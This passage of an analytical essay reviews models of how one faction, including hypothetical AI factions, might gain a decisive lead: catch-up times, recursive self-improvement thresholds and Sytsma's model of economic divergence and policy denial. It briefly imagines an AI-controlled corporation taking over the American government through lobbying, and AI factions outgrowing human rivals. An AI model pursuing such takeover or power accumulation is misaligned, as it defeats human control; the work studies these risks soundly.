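One reader of the review asked whether a decisive advantage should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. If so, it might not matter that time leads shrink. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and admitted his model was rough. He had assumed power comes from a lead in time and that the time needed shrinks as progress speeds up. He thought a better model might tie power directly to ideas, and hoped for historical data showing that the years needed for a decisive lead had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year.

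The choice greatly affects how to interpret the table above. If each idea raises capability by 1 per cent, a lead of 300 ideas makes the leader about 20 times as capable as its rival, and a lead of 330 makes it about 27 times as capable. The leader's advantage has grown even though its rival is now only four months behind.

But the 2019 argument still fails when leads are counted in ideas, if 30 industrial-age years is the right standard. At 100 ideas a year, a 30-year lead is 3,000 ideas. A project three years ahead has a lead of 300, a tenth of what it needs. After a tenfold speed-up, 3,000 ideas take three years and the project's 300 take 0.3 years, so general acceleration brings it no closer to the lead it needs, whether measured in ideas or years.

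How long a lead lasts matters as well as its size, because the leader needs time to build factories and weapons and to persuade people. A 27-fold advantage that lasts four months may be worth less than a 5-fold advantage that lasts three years, particularly to a faction that starts without its own machinery. In the same discussion, a reader noted that turning ideas into capability is unusually easy in software, but that a strategic threat must eventually involve something other than software. AI factions could plan and write code much faster than humans, so more of their work would speed up along with research, but the physical part would speed up less.

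Christiano had disputed the 2019 argument on other grounds. He thought that selling technology usually earns more than hoarding it, so he expected a project that hoarded its technology to fall behind in computing power. He also argued that a project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large share of world spending, making it more like a coalition of states than a company. Kokotajlo replied that investors often support unprofitable AI companies for years, and that a government could tax a booming economy to pay for a secretive project.

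They disagreed less about large states. The review quotes Christiano as agreeing that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation, already controlled by its AI systems, taking over the American government through lobbying and activism without having to fight it. If A, B and C each hold a third of the world's capability, they are more like Christiano's major powers than his start-ups, so his doubts about small projects give little reason to think B and C are safe.

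### How long could the leader stop?

The catch-up time is how long a leading faction could pause its progress without losing its lead, for instance to check that a new generation of its AI systems still shared its goals. It can be much longer or somewhat shorter than the calendar lead.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by about 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models (training new models on their outputs) and from using algorithms that Americans discovered. After a halt, China would have no new American models or algorithms to copy.

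Gan turned this into a formula. The follower advances at speed *a* through its own research and copies a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. The gap *G* is a difference on an index of capability here, and no longer a ratio. If the leader halts and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

Copying is fast at first, but slows as the gap closes, and the last stretch depends almost entirely on the follower's own research. For a follower that had been keeping pace from six months behind, a catch-up time of 12 months implies that copying supplied about 80 per cent of its progress. A follower that relies less on copying catches up sooner. In the full model, where computing power keeps growing, six months of lag can mean any of the following:

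| Follower six months behind | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 81% of its initial progress comes from copying | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 7.6 |
| No copying | 6.0 |
| No copying, and as much computing as the leader | 4.4 |

The last follower needs less than six months because it has more computing power than the leader had at the same stage. AI factions of roughly equal size would be closer to this case than to the United States and China. If A led such a rival by six months, it would have little time to stop and check anything.

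A leader risks its lead less by slowing down than by stopping. In Gan's model, a follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. At the same level of capability, the main follower's research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed, so the leader could cut the share of its computing used for capability research from 50 per cent to under 1 per cent and still stay ahead, though only just.

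Gan also found that the time to respond can shrink while the capability gap stays the same. If both sides pause AI research but keep installing chips, a follower that secretly restarts at once needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that waits a year before restarting needs 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs only 5.7. Two factions that agreed to stop AI research but kept building data centres would therefore have less and less time to respond to a betrayal.

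These figures illustrate the mechanism but are a poor guide to actual leads. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates, and used them to infer what share of the gap a follower copies. The formula also assumes that this share stays the same however wide the gap is, which conflicts with Bostrom's point that a follower can fall too far behind to use the leader's discoveries. If Bostrom is right, a follower facing a very large gap would take longer to catch up than the formula implies.

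### What happens when progress levels off?

The gap of 2^(*T*/*D*) lasts only while the leader keeps doubling. Suppose A is three months ahead of B and both double every month, so A is eight times as capable. A then reaches a limit that neither can pass. The gap falls to fourfold after one month and twofold after two, and B reaches the same limit after three. Faster growth before the limit would have made the gap larger, but B would still have closed it in three months.

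The gap can also be at its widest just before it starts to close. In Gan's model, the leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering, which scores 0 on the capability index, to surpassing human scientists in every field, which scores 1. The first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Under Gan's equations, a rival following the same path six months later would be 0.06 behind at the start and 0.71 behind when the leader reached 1. If progress ended at that level, the rival would catch up six months later.

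Gradual slowing also shrinks the gap, even before anyone reaches a limit. If each doubling takes longer than the last, a lead of the same number of months contains fewer doublings. *Against racing to AGI* cites diminishing returns to computing power and data as a reason to doubt that anyone will get far ahead, because diminishing returns make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it.

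Progress could also level off in one field while it takes off in another. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that a new line of research brings rapid gains until the easy discoveries run out, and that projects would pursue different lines at different times. For a brief period, A might be far ahead in robotics while B is far ahead in cyberattack, which would make a single figure for the gap between them less meaningful.

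An essay in Lawfare argues that AI has no finish line comparable to landing on the Moon, and that new weapons have historically given only temporary advantages because other countries able to build them soon did. This history is good evidence that a technological lead alone seldom lasts, but weaker evidence about what a leader could do in the meantime. A temporary advantage has permanent effects if the leader uses it to destroy a rival's data centres or take unclaimed resources.

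A leader could also use its software advantage to gain a hardware advantage, which would shrink more slowly. Sytsma's model for RAND tracks the gap in hardware separately from the gap in the quality of technology, and the two need not close at the same time. If A used its three months of better software to secure twice as many chips as B, B could reach the same software limit and still run only half as many AI workers.

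## Does AI that improves AI give increasing returns?

A fixed calendar lead became a large gap when the leader's own work accelerated its progress. AI research might have this effect, because better AI systems can do more of the research that produces their successors. When hardware is held fixed, this cycle is the software feedback loop. Many writers call it recursive self-improvement, and its most extreme form an intelligence explosion.

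A loop in which AI improves AI does not have to speed up. Engineers have long worked in a similar loop, using better chips to run better tools for designing chips. Each improvement also uses up a discovery, and the remaining ones may be harder to make. The loop gives increasing returns only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

### Adding up the loops

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable AI with half the computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700.

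The test concerns the elasticity of new algorithmic progress to existing progress. This is the percentage by which the yearly improvement in algorithms changes when they are 1 per cent more efficient to begin with and everything else stays the same.

Existing progress affects new progress in two ways. First, earlier ideas make later ones easier or harder to find, and in industries from farming to semiconductors the elasticity of this direct loop is well below one. Second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one, progress accelerates by itself.

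Suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.4. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.2 per cent, the loop through AI also has a strength of 0.4. The total is 0.8, so percentage growth slows as algorithms improve. If AI's help with discovery were twice as strong, the total would be 1.2 and each doubling would take less time than the last.

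The total is the exponent 1 + *e* in the growth law, so a lead in software shrinks below one, stays constant at one and widens above it. Suppose A is three months ahead of B, A's software at first takes 4.5 months to double in efficiency, and neither learns anything from the other:

| Total elasticity | A's software compared with B's at the start | After 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 × | 1.4 × |
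| 1 | 1.6 × | 1.6 × |
| 1.1 | 1.5 × | 1.8 × |
| 1.39 | 1.5 × | 10.5 × |

A total only slightly above one makes little difference in that time, so it also matters how far above one the total is.

### Where the 15 and 9 per cent come from

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI does not yet improve AI research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The threshold for self-accelerating progress is a 15 per cent rise in research productivity for each additional point on the index. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

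The 15 per cent depends on two other numbers. The first is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing power that leading developers put into research, so the return is about one. The second is how much the index rises when algorithms improve. Based on how scores rise with computing power, algorithms must improve by about 15 per cent to raise the index by one point.

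At a return of one, gaining a point takes about 15 per cent more research effort. If the new point raises research productivity by more than that, the next point takes less time than the last. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised the company's research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

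The economists got the 9 per cent by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not shown conclusively that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

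The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the engineers were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 per cent for each of the same 16 points. Engineering is only part of research, so a gain in engineering raises total research productivity by less.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Published estimates of how quickly algorithms improve differ widely, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover everything. Putting them into the same formula, with research effort still tripling each year, gives very different results:

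| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × (small training runs) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 × (the largest training runs) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 × (the value used) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 × (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough. Research effort may also be growing much faster than assumed, which would make the return to research lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

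An average over 16 points can also hide a trend. If the first points added 3 per cent each and the latest added 15, the average could still be 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Because so many of the inputs are weak, their calculation is more useful for identifying which quantities to measure than for estimating how close the threshold is.

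### What if AI did all the research?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered a later stage, when AI systems can do every task in AI research. They compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers improving it had grown. For instance, the computing power needed to run leading image-recognition systems fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which in their model means that progress would keep accelerating even on fixed hardware.

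The two results are compatible, because the loop could be too weak today but strong enough once people are no longer needed. In models of full automation, doubling the efficiency of software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so a 1 per cent improvement in software gives 1 per cent more research effort. On the 9 per cent estimate, the same improvement now gives only about 0.6 per cent more.

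Under full automation, AI progress accelerates if the return to research, usually written *r*, is above one. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so *r* is clearly above one in only one of the three fields. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes earlier estimates for software as suggestive of explosive growth but not conclusive.

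Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, worked out how fast the acceleration would be. Progress follows

*dS/dt* = *c* × *S*^(1 + λ − β)

where *S* is the quality of software and *c* is a constant. The return *r* is λ/β, with λ for the response to research effort and β for the growing difficulty, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model of the economy. Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the total elasticity is 1.39, as in the last row of the first table. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth at the old pace takes about five weeks.

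A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of discovery by 2.6. Models of this kind usually assume that λ is at most one, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ were one and *r* stayed the same, the total elasticity would be 1.28 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, which is still fast compared with the usual pace of research.

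More seriously, the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the apparent gains from better software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, helps large systems far more than small ones. On fixed hardware, *r* could be lower, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow research further. Other biases run in the opposite direction, since most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and more capable researchers may be worth more than a larger number of mediocre ones.

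Full automation could create a large gap even if *r* is below one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI systems with expert ability cost as much to run as today's, while leading developers employ thousands. With diminishing returns, this would be a one-off jump, and the first faction's lead would shrink once rivals automated their own research. Research may also be automated gradually, which would make the jump smaller. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden modelled a mixed workforce of humans and AI, in which AI's share of the labour grows as it becomes more efficient.

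### The time each generation takes

These equations treat progress as continuous, but an AI has to finish designing, training and testing its successor before the successor can help with research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time always stays above some minimum greater than zero, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, because only a limited number of cycles can finish before any given date.

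A minimum generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth can still speed up enormously. In one of Ord's examples, each generation adds the square of the existing capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four generations, which would take a year at three months each. A rival one generation behind would fall further behind, facing a leader first twice as capable, then 3, 7 and 43 times as capable. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make it more likely that the winner takes all.

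Training runs at leading developers can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers might shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Eth and Davidson also treat this as one reason to think that long training runs would slow an acceleration without ending it. If two factions each grew by 50 per cent per generation, one that took four months per generation would grow 3.4-fold in a year, and one that took six months would grow 2.25-fold. The faster faction would pull ahead even if its ideas were no better. But a faction in a hurry has less time to check that each successor shares its goals.

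### What developers report about themselves

Developers' own figures show AI taking over research work quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that its model Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. In an Anthropic test of choosing the next step in a project, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than the company's researchers 64 per cent of the time.

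The 26 per cent is a share of work, not a gain in speed. If it counts tasks by the time people would have needed for them, and Claude did all those tasks instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The figure also leaves out how much people have to check and redo. The amount of code is an even looser measure. Anthropic reported that it merged eight times as many lines per engineer in early 2026 as in 2024, but that does not necessarily mean it made eight times as many discoveries.

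Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Developers choose what to publish, and a company might gain customers or investors by appearing close to full automation. Staff can also misjudge their own productivity. A study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed them down, while people later reported large benefits in surveys. Tools have improved since then, so the study is weak evidence of the size of today's gains, but it is a good reason to run experiments as well as surveys.

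Faster progress would not by itself show that returns are increasing either. Sunehag's criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) is that each generation of a self-improving system makes comparable further improvements with less work. A developer that doubles its chips and staff may progress faster even though each improvement takes more work than the last. Conversely, Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that a self-improvement loop can cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. To distinguish these cases, outsiders would need to know how much developers spend on staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, and how much progress each brings.

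### Skill at research and broader capability

An AI could become much better at improving AI without improving as much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into algorithmic research, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for this feedback loop to accelerate. Broad capabilities also accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them, and better algorithms could help less where data are scarce.

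Research on algorithms suits AI because a program can often test quickly whether a change has worked. Mathematics and much of programming have the same advantage, but a biology experiment or a negotiation with a foreign government gives slower and less certain results. If A led only in easily tested tasks, it might be far better than B at training AI and writing software, but little better at running factories or winning allies. Its advantage in cyberattacks could still be dangerous, and a discovery from its algorithm research, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, could carry over to everything else.

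Even the narrow loop may stall at a bottleneck. If AI can improve only one of two training steps that each use half the computing power, it can at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to produce spurts of accelerating growth that end when AI runs out of things it can easily improve.

METR saw something similar when it used AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars of each run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. One task on a small model is limited evidence about a whole research programme. If this pattern holds more widely, a leader would gain little from buying more AI research time until its systems could find the harder improvements.

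### Private gains and shared gains

Increasing returns widen a lead only if the leader keeps enough of its discoveries to itself, and Burtsev's model can be used to calculate how much is enough. His reproduction number compares how strongly a small gain in capability boosts later research with how much harder it makes further progress. A number above one means the gain grows from one generation to the next. With several actors, the model also includes the boost each receives from the others' gains.

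Suppose two equal factions each have a loop with a strength of 0.6 and also receive a boost of 0.6 from the other's progress. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they reach 1.2 and both do. A small gap between them still closes, because each faction's discoveries help its rival as much as itself. If delays are ignored, the equations imply that a small gap between equal factions widens only if the strength of each one's own loop, minus the boost from the other, exceeds one. Even if each loop had a strength of 1.2, enough to accelerate by itself, a boost of 0.3 from the rival would make the gap shrink.

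Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* are for a whole field. They measured research effort partly by counting everyone who had published in the field, and those researchers could read one another's work. A faction working alone would have to make all its own discoveries, so an *r* of 1.4 for the field does not show that any one faction could accelerate without the rest.

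## Can a leader pull away through revenue, deployment and hardware alone?

A leader whose software research does not accelerate by itself might still pull away by putting more AI to work, learning from its use and spending the income on hardware. Sytsma modelled this process for two economies, a leader and a follower. The leader gains what he calls a decisive economic advantage once the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes what the leader could do with its wealth, whatever its intentions, and the leader does not need military superiority to have this advantage.

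The model separates leads in technology (how good the AI systems are), deployment (how much of the economy's work they do) and hardware (the chips, data centres and power they run on). In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma points out that such gains in efficiency can close a gap in technology without closing the gaps in deployment and hardware.

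### The three equations

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of zero means they are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 1.6 five times and 4.6 a hundred times. Doubling a gap therefore squares the ratio. If Δx, Δz, Δh and Δy are the gaps in technology, deployment, hardware and income, the equations are

*d*Δx/*dt* = φ + λx × Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

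*d*Δz/*dt* = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

*d*Δh/*dt* = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The symbols have different meanings here from those in the growth models above:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Outside advantages in technology, deployment and hardware, which fade after a head start | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of a technology lead on itself: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI widens the lead | −0.30 to 0.50 |
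| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology spreads deployment | 0 to 1 |
| λz | How fast a deployment lead wears away | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ | How strongly a lack of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much hardware extra income adds | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | How fast a hardware lead wears away | −0.37 to −0.10 |

At a λ of −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. The first equation uses a minimum because a leader learns only from AI systems it has the hardware to run. In the model, hardware is scarce when the leader's deployment lead would otherwise exceed its hardware lead.

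If investment responds quickly, the leader's income advantage is its technology advantage multiplied by its advantage in deployed AI, which hardware limits. A leader with technology twice as good and three times as much AI at work then has six times the follower's income. Slow investment mainly delays a divergence and does not prevent it.

Sytsma based some of the ranges on history. The range for λz reflects the spread of smartphones, and the range for λh reflects the years it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He had no comparable evidence for β and ρ, so he tried values ranging from no effect to a dominant effect.

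### Learning from deployment

Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. A technology lead spreads deployment at the rate ρ × Δx, while the deployment lead wears away at |λz| × Δz. These balance when the deployment lead is ρ/|λz| times the technology lead. Deployment on that scale adds βρ/|λz| × Δx to the technology lead each year, and catching up takes away |λx| × Δx. If both λx and λz are negative, the lead grows when the gain exceeds the loss, or

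βρ > λx × λz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It can widen a lead even if technology keeps spreading to the follower and AI doesn't speed up AI research.

One of his illustrative scenarios, the "stable gap", sets all three λs at −0.15, with β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.08, which is larger than λx × λz at 0.0225, so the gap would grow despite the scenario's name, eventually doubling every 5.2 years. A leader with technology 1.5 times as good as its rival's would have technology about 2.3 times as good after one doubling, 5 times after two and 26 times after three.

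How large β is depends on what a leader learns from deployment. A leader whose AI handles a million customer complaints may learn how to handle complaints, but this might do very little to improve its next model. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding when to adopt AI, separates learning in production from learning in small trials. A company may learn a lot in production, but that knowledge has limited value if it can't be separated from a brittle system. The company can learn more of lasting use from a small trial designed around methods that work with any model. An AI faction would face the same problem when it replaced its models, so a large lead in deployment might bring only a small lead in technology.

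### Spending income on hardware

When hardware is scarce, a technology lead has to raise income first, and the income then buys hardware on which more AI can run and learn. The hardware lead settles where μ × (Δx + Δh) equals |λh| × Δh. Following the same steps as before, the technology lead grows if

βμ > λx × (λh + μ)

In the "stable gap" scenario, βμ is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.015, so the gap closes. But it eventually takes about 32 years to halve, so it looks stable in a 20-year simulation. If hardware were plentiful, the gap between the same two factions would widen instead of slowly closing.

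| Scenario | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625: gap closes | 0.0005 < 0.06: gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225: gap grows | 0.01 < 0.015: gap closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04: gap grows | 0.09 > 0.02: gap grows |

A shortage of hardware can protect the leader. If the leader can use its income to buy more of the scarce chips, the follower's lower income becomes a lasting handicap, which Sytsma calls a hardware moat.

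How well higher income protects a leader's position depends on how much more hardware it buys. At the "stable gap" values, a leader with ten times the follower's income would in the long run hold only about 2.2 times as much hardware. That ratio might be reasonable for two countries, since a worried follower can spend a larger share of its income on chips.

Two AI factions that each spent the same share of income on hardware would have hardware in proportion to their incomes. In the equations, this means μ equals |λh|. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, so any learning from deployment makes the lead grow. Raising μ from 0.05 to 0.15 would turn the "stable gap" into one that doubles about every six years. Growth in hardware alone would only keep shares constant, as in the replication argument.

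### Do AI companies reinvest this way?

Sytsma chose μ to represent spending of 0.3 to 10 per cent of national output on AI infrastructure, and AI companies now spend within that range. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, or about 0.7 per cent of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. But μ measures how much faster a richer competitor adds hardware than a poorer one, which the share of output spent does not show.

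Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing. In the first half of 2025, it had revenue of $1.16 billion and spent $2.33 billion on computing. Revenue rose fourteenfold while computing spending rose less than fourfold, so computing spending fell from twice the company's revenue to about 55 per cent of it.

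Much of the money for hardware comes from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, or about 25 years' revenue at the rate of early 2026. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Even Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $9.07 billion more than it took in during the third quarter of 2026 (The Business Times, *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, 2026).

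Outside investment can help either the leader or its followers. A follower with convincing prospects can buy chips with investors' money long before it earns enough to pay for them, which weakens the link between revenue and hardware. But if investors mostly back whoever is ahead, a small lead in revenue could become a large lead in hardware. The leader's spending may also help its competitors. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it, so some of what Anthropic spends on growth becomes their revenue.

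A leader that stops investing can lose its position quickly. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market in which the leading AI firm stops its research while its competitors continue. The leader's relative position then falls by about 23 per cent a year, enough to halve it in three years. Sytsma's two economies save the same share of their income, so his simulations don't cover the case where a follower overtakes the leader by saving more.

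### Four thousand simulated races

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with coefficients drawn at random from their ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. In about 21 per cent of runs, the feedback was too weak to keep any lead from eventually closing. In 51 per cent, the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's by year 20. In the other 28 per cent, the lead was widening but had not reached that size by then. A leader that was a hundred times richer and spent a tenth of its output on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output on hardware a year.

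In those 28 per cent of runs, the average income ratio was only 1.3 after 20 years, so a lead that widens in principle may still matter little within a lifetime.

Longer head starts hardly affected how often leads widened, but they made the gaps larger. With fast investment, a hundredfold gap opened in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent of runs with a two-year one. At the top of the range, two years of outside advantage alone would start the leader with technology about seven times as good as the follower's.

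Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had a positive λx, meaning that a lead in technology widened on its own. Another 80 runs reached that gap by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel. The flywheel rarely produces so large a gap because growing deployment uses up the available hardware, after which further growth depends on income. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

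The 96 per cent says little about how likely each route is in reality. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight were positive by assumption. In 4,000 runs, that is about 2,500 positive draws and 1,500 negative ones. About 78 per cent of the positive draws therefore led to a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the negative ones. Other views about the chance of a positive λx would give very different totals, even if nothing else changed:

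| Chance that λx is positive | Chance of a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 62.5% (as drawn) | 51% |
| 100% | 78% |

For small gaps, λx is roughly software's growth rate multiplied by *e*, the exponent in the growth law, minus whatever leaks to the follower. It is positive only if software gives increasing returns strong enough to outweigh the leakage, which nobody has shown. Sytsma found that using other values for capital's share of income, depreciation and the size of the final gap hardly changed the results. The range chosen for λx matters far more.

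The top of that range also involves a questionable step. Sytsma took Eth and Davidson's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and supposed that automation makes the leader's progress four times as fast. He assumed that half of the extra progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of that stays with the leader. Together, these figures add about 0.5 a year, in logarithmic terms, to the growth rate of the leader's technology.

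But in the equations, λx multiplies the size of the gap. With λx at 0.5, the leader's extra growth is 0.35 a year when its technology is twice as good and 2.3 a year when it is a hundred times as good. Nothing in the original estimate justifies this increase. Even a constant 0.5 a year would open a hundredfold technology gap in about nine years, but only if the follower did not automate its own research in all that time.

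### Stopping a leader that is five times richer

Sytsma also tested what a follower could still do once the leader was five times richer. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and restarted them from the point where the gap was fivefold, with one of two policies in place.

"Full-stack denial" limits the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. Its strong version cuts β and μ by 30 per cent, increases the effect of hardware shortages, and lowers λx by 0.06 and λh by 0.03. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, which slows deployment and reduces what the leader learns from it.

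| Policy | Hundredfold gap prevented, with self-reinforcing technology | Prevented, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The flywheel scenario shows why strong denial can work. With scarce hardware, the gap eventually doubles about every four and a half years. Strong denial lowers βμ from 0.09 to 0.044 and raises the right-hand side of the inequality from 0.02 to 0.042. The gap still grows, but it would take more than a century to double.

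Where technology reinforces itself, denial mostly affects deployment and hardware and does little to change the source of the divergence. It reduces λx directly, but by at most 0.06, so a λx of 0.25 would still be at least 0.19. The low success rate therefore partly reflects the strength of the policy Sytsma chose to test, and does not show that a more drastic one would fail. The 92.8 per cent figure is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

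Sytsma concludes that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late. This best fits the cases with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if it began early, but only 11.5 per cent of the time if it began at a fivefold gap. It fits the other cases less well. Strong denial worked about equally well there over a range of early starting points, and tripling the strength of the policy at a fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30 to 93 per cent.

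These successes also conflict with the definition of a decisive economic advantage. If a follower can still stop the leader in nine cases out of ten after falling fivefold behind, the leader does not yet have an advantage that the follower cannot undo. In the simulations, a run counts as decisive if the lead is widening by itself, which is a much weaker condition.

The model also leaves out how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would carry out such a policy. The follower would probably need help from whoever makes the chips or supplies the power. American export controls on chips are a poor precedent, because they are a case of the country that leads in AI restricting the one behind it.

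### Human workers, catch-up and allies

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. An appendix relaxes this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between AI and human labour. The following table shows how much a 1 per cent increase in AI labour would then raise the total effective labour of an economy:

| σ | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 100 times human labour |
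|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitution | 0.91% | 0.99% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 0.91% |
| 0.5 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Sytsma argues that imperfect substitution dampens the feedback while people still matter to production, but not once AI does most of the work. The table shows that this is true only if σ is above 1. Below 1, each addition of AI labour is worth less than the one before, and a huge lead in deployment brings little extra income. Economists who stress bottlenecks use values below 1, but these usually describe substitution between tasks, not between people and AI.

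In the model, catch-up closes the same share of a gap each year, however wide the gap is. Sytsma notes that if catch-up strengthened as the gap grew, leads would widen under fewer conditions, and any that did widen would level off at a very large but finite size.

He also leaves out alliances and most trade. Selling AI products to the follower could raise both incomes and might discourage the follower from developing its own. With only two economies, the follower has no possible ally. If A had five times the income of B and of C, it would have only two and a half times their combined income. B and C together could buy more hardware than either alone and might share what they learnt from deployment. But the three factions began as equals, so A outgrew the other two combined long before its lead reached fivefold. A coalition that relies on being larger than A would have had to form before that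 happened.

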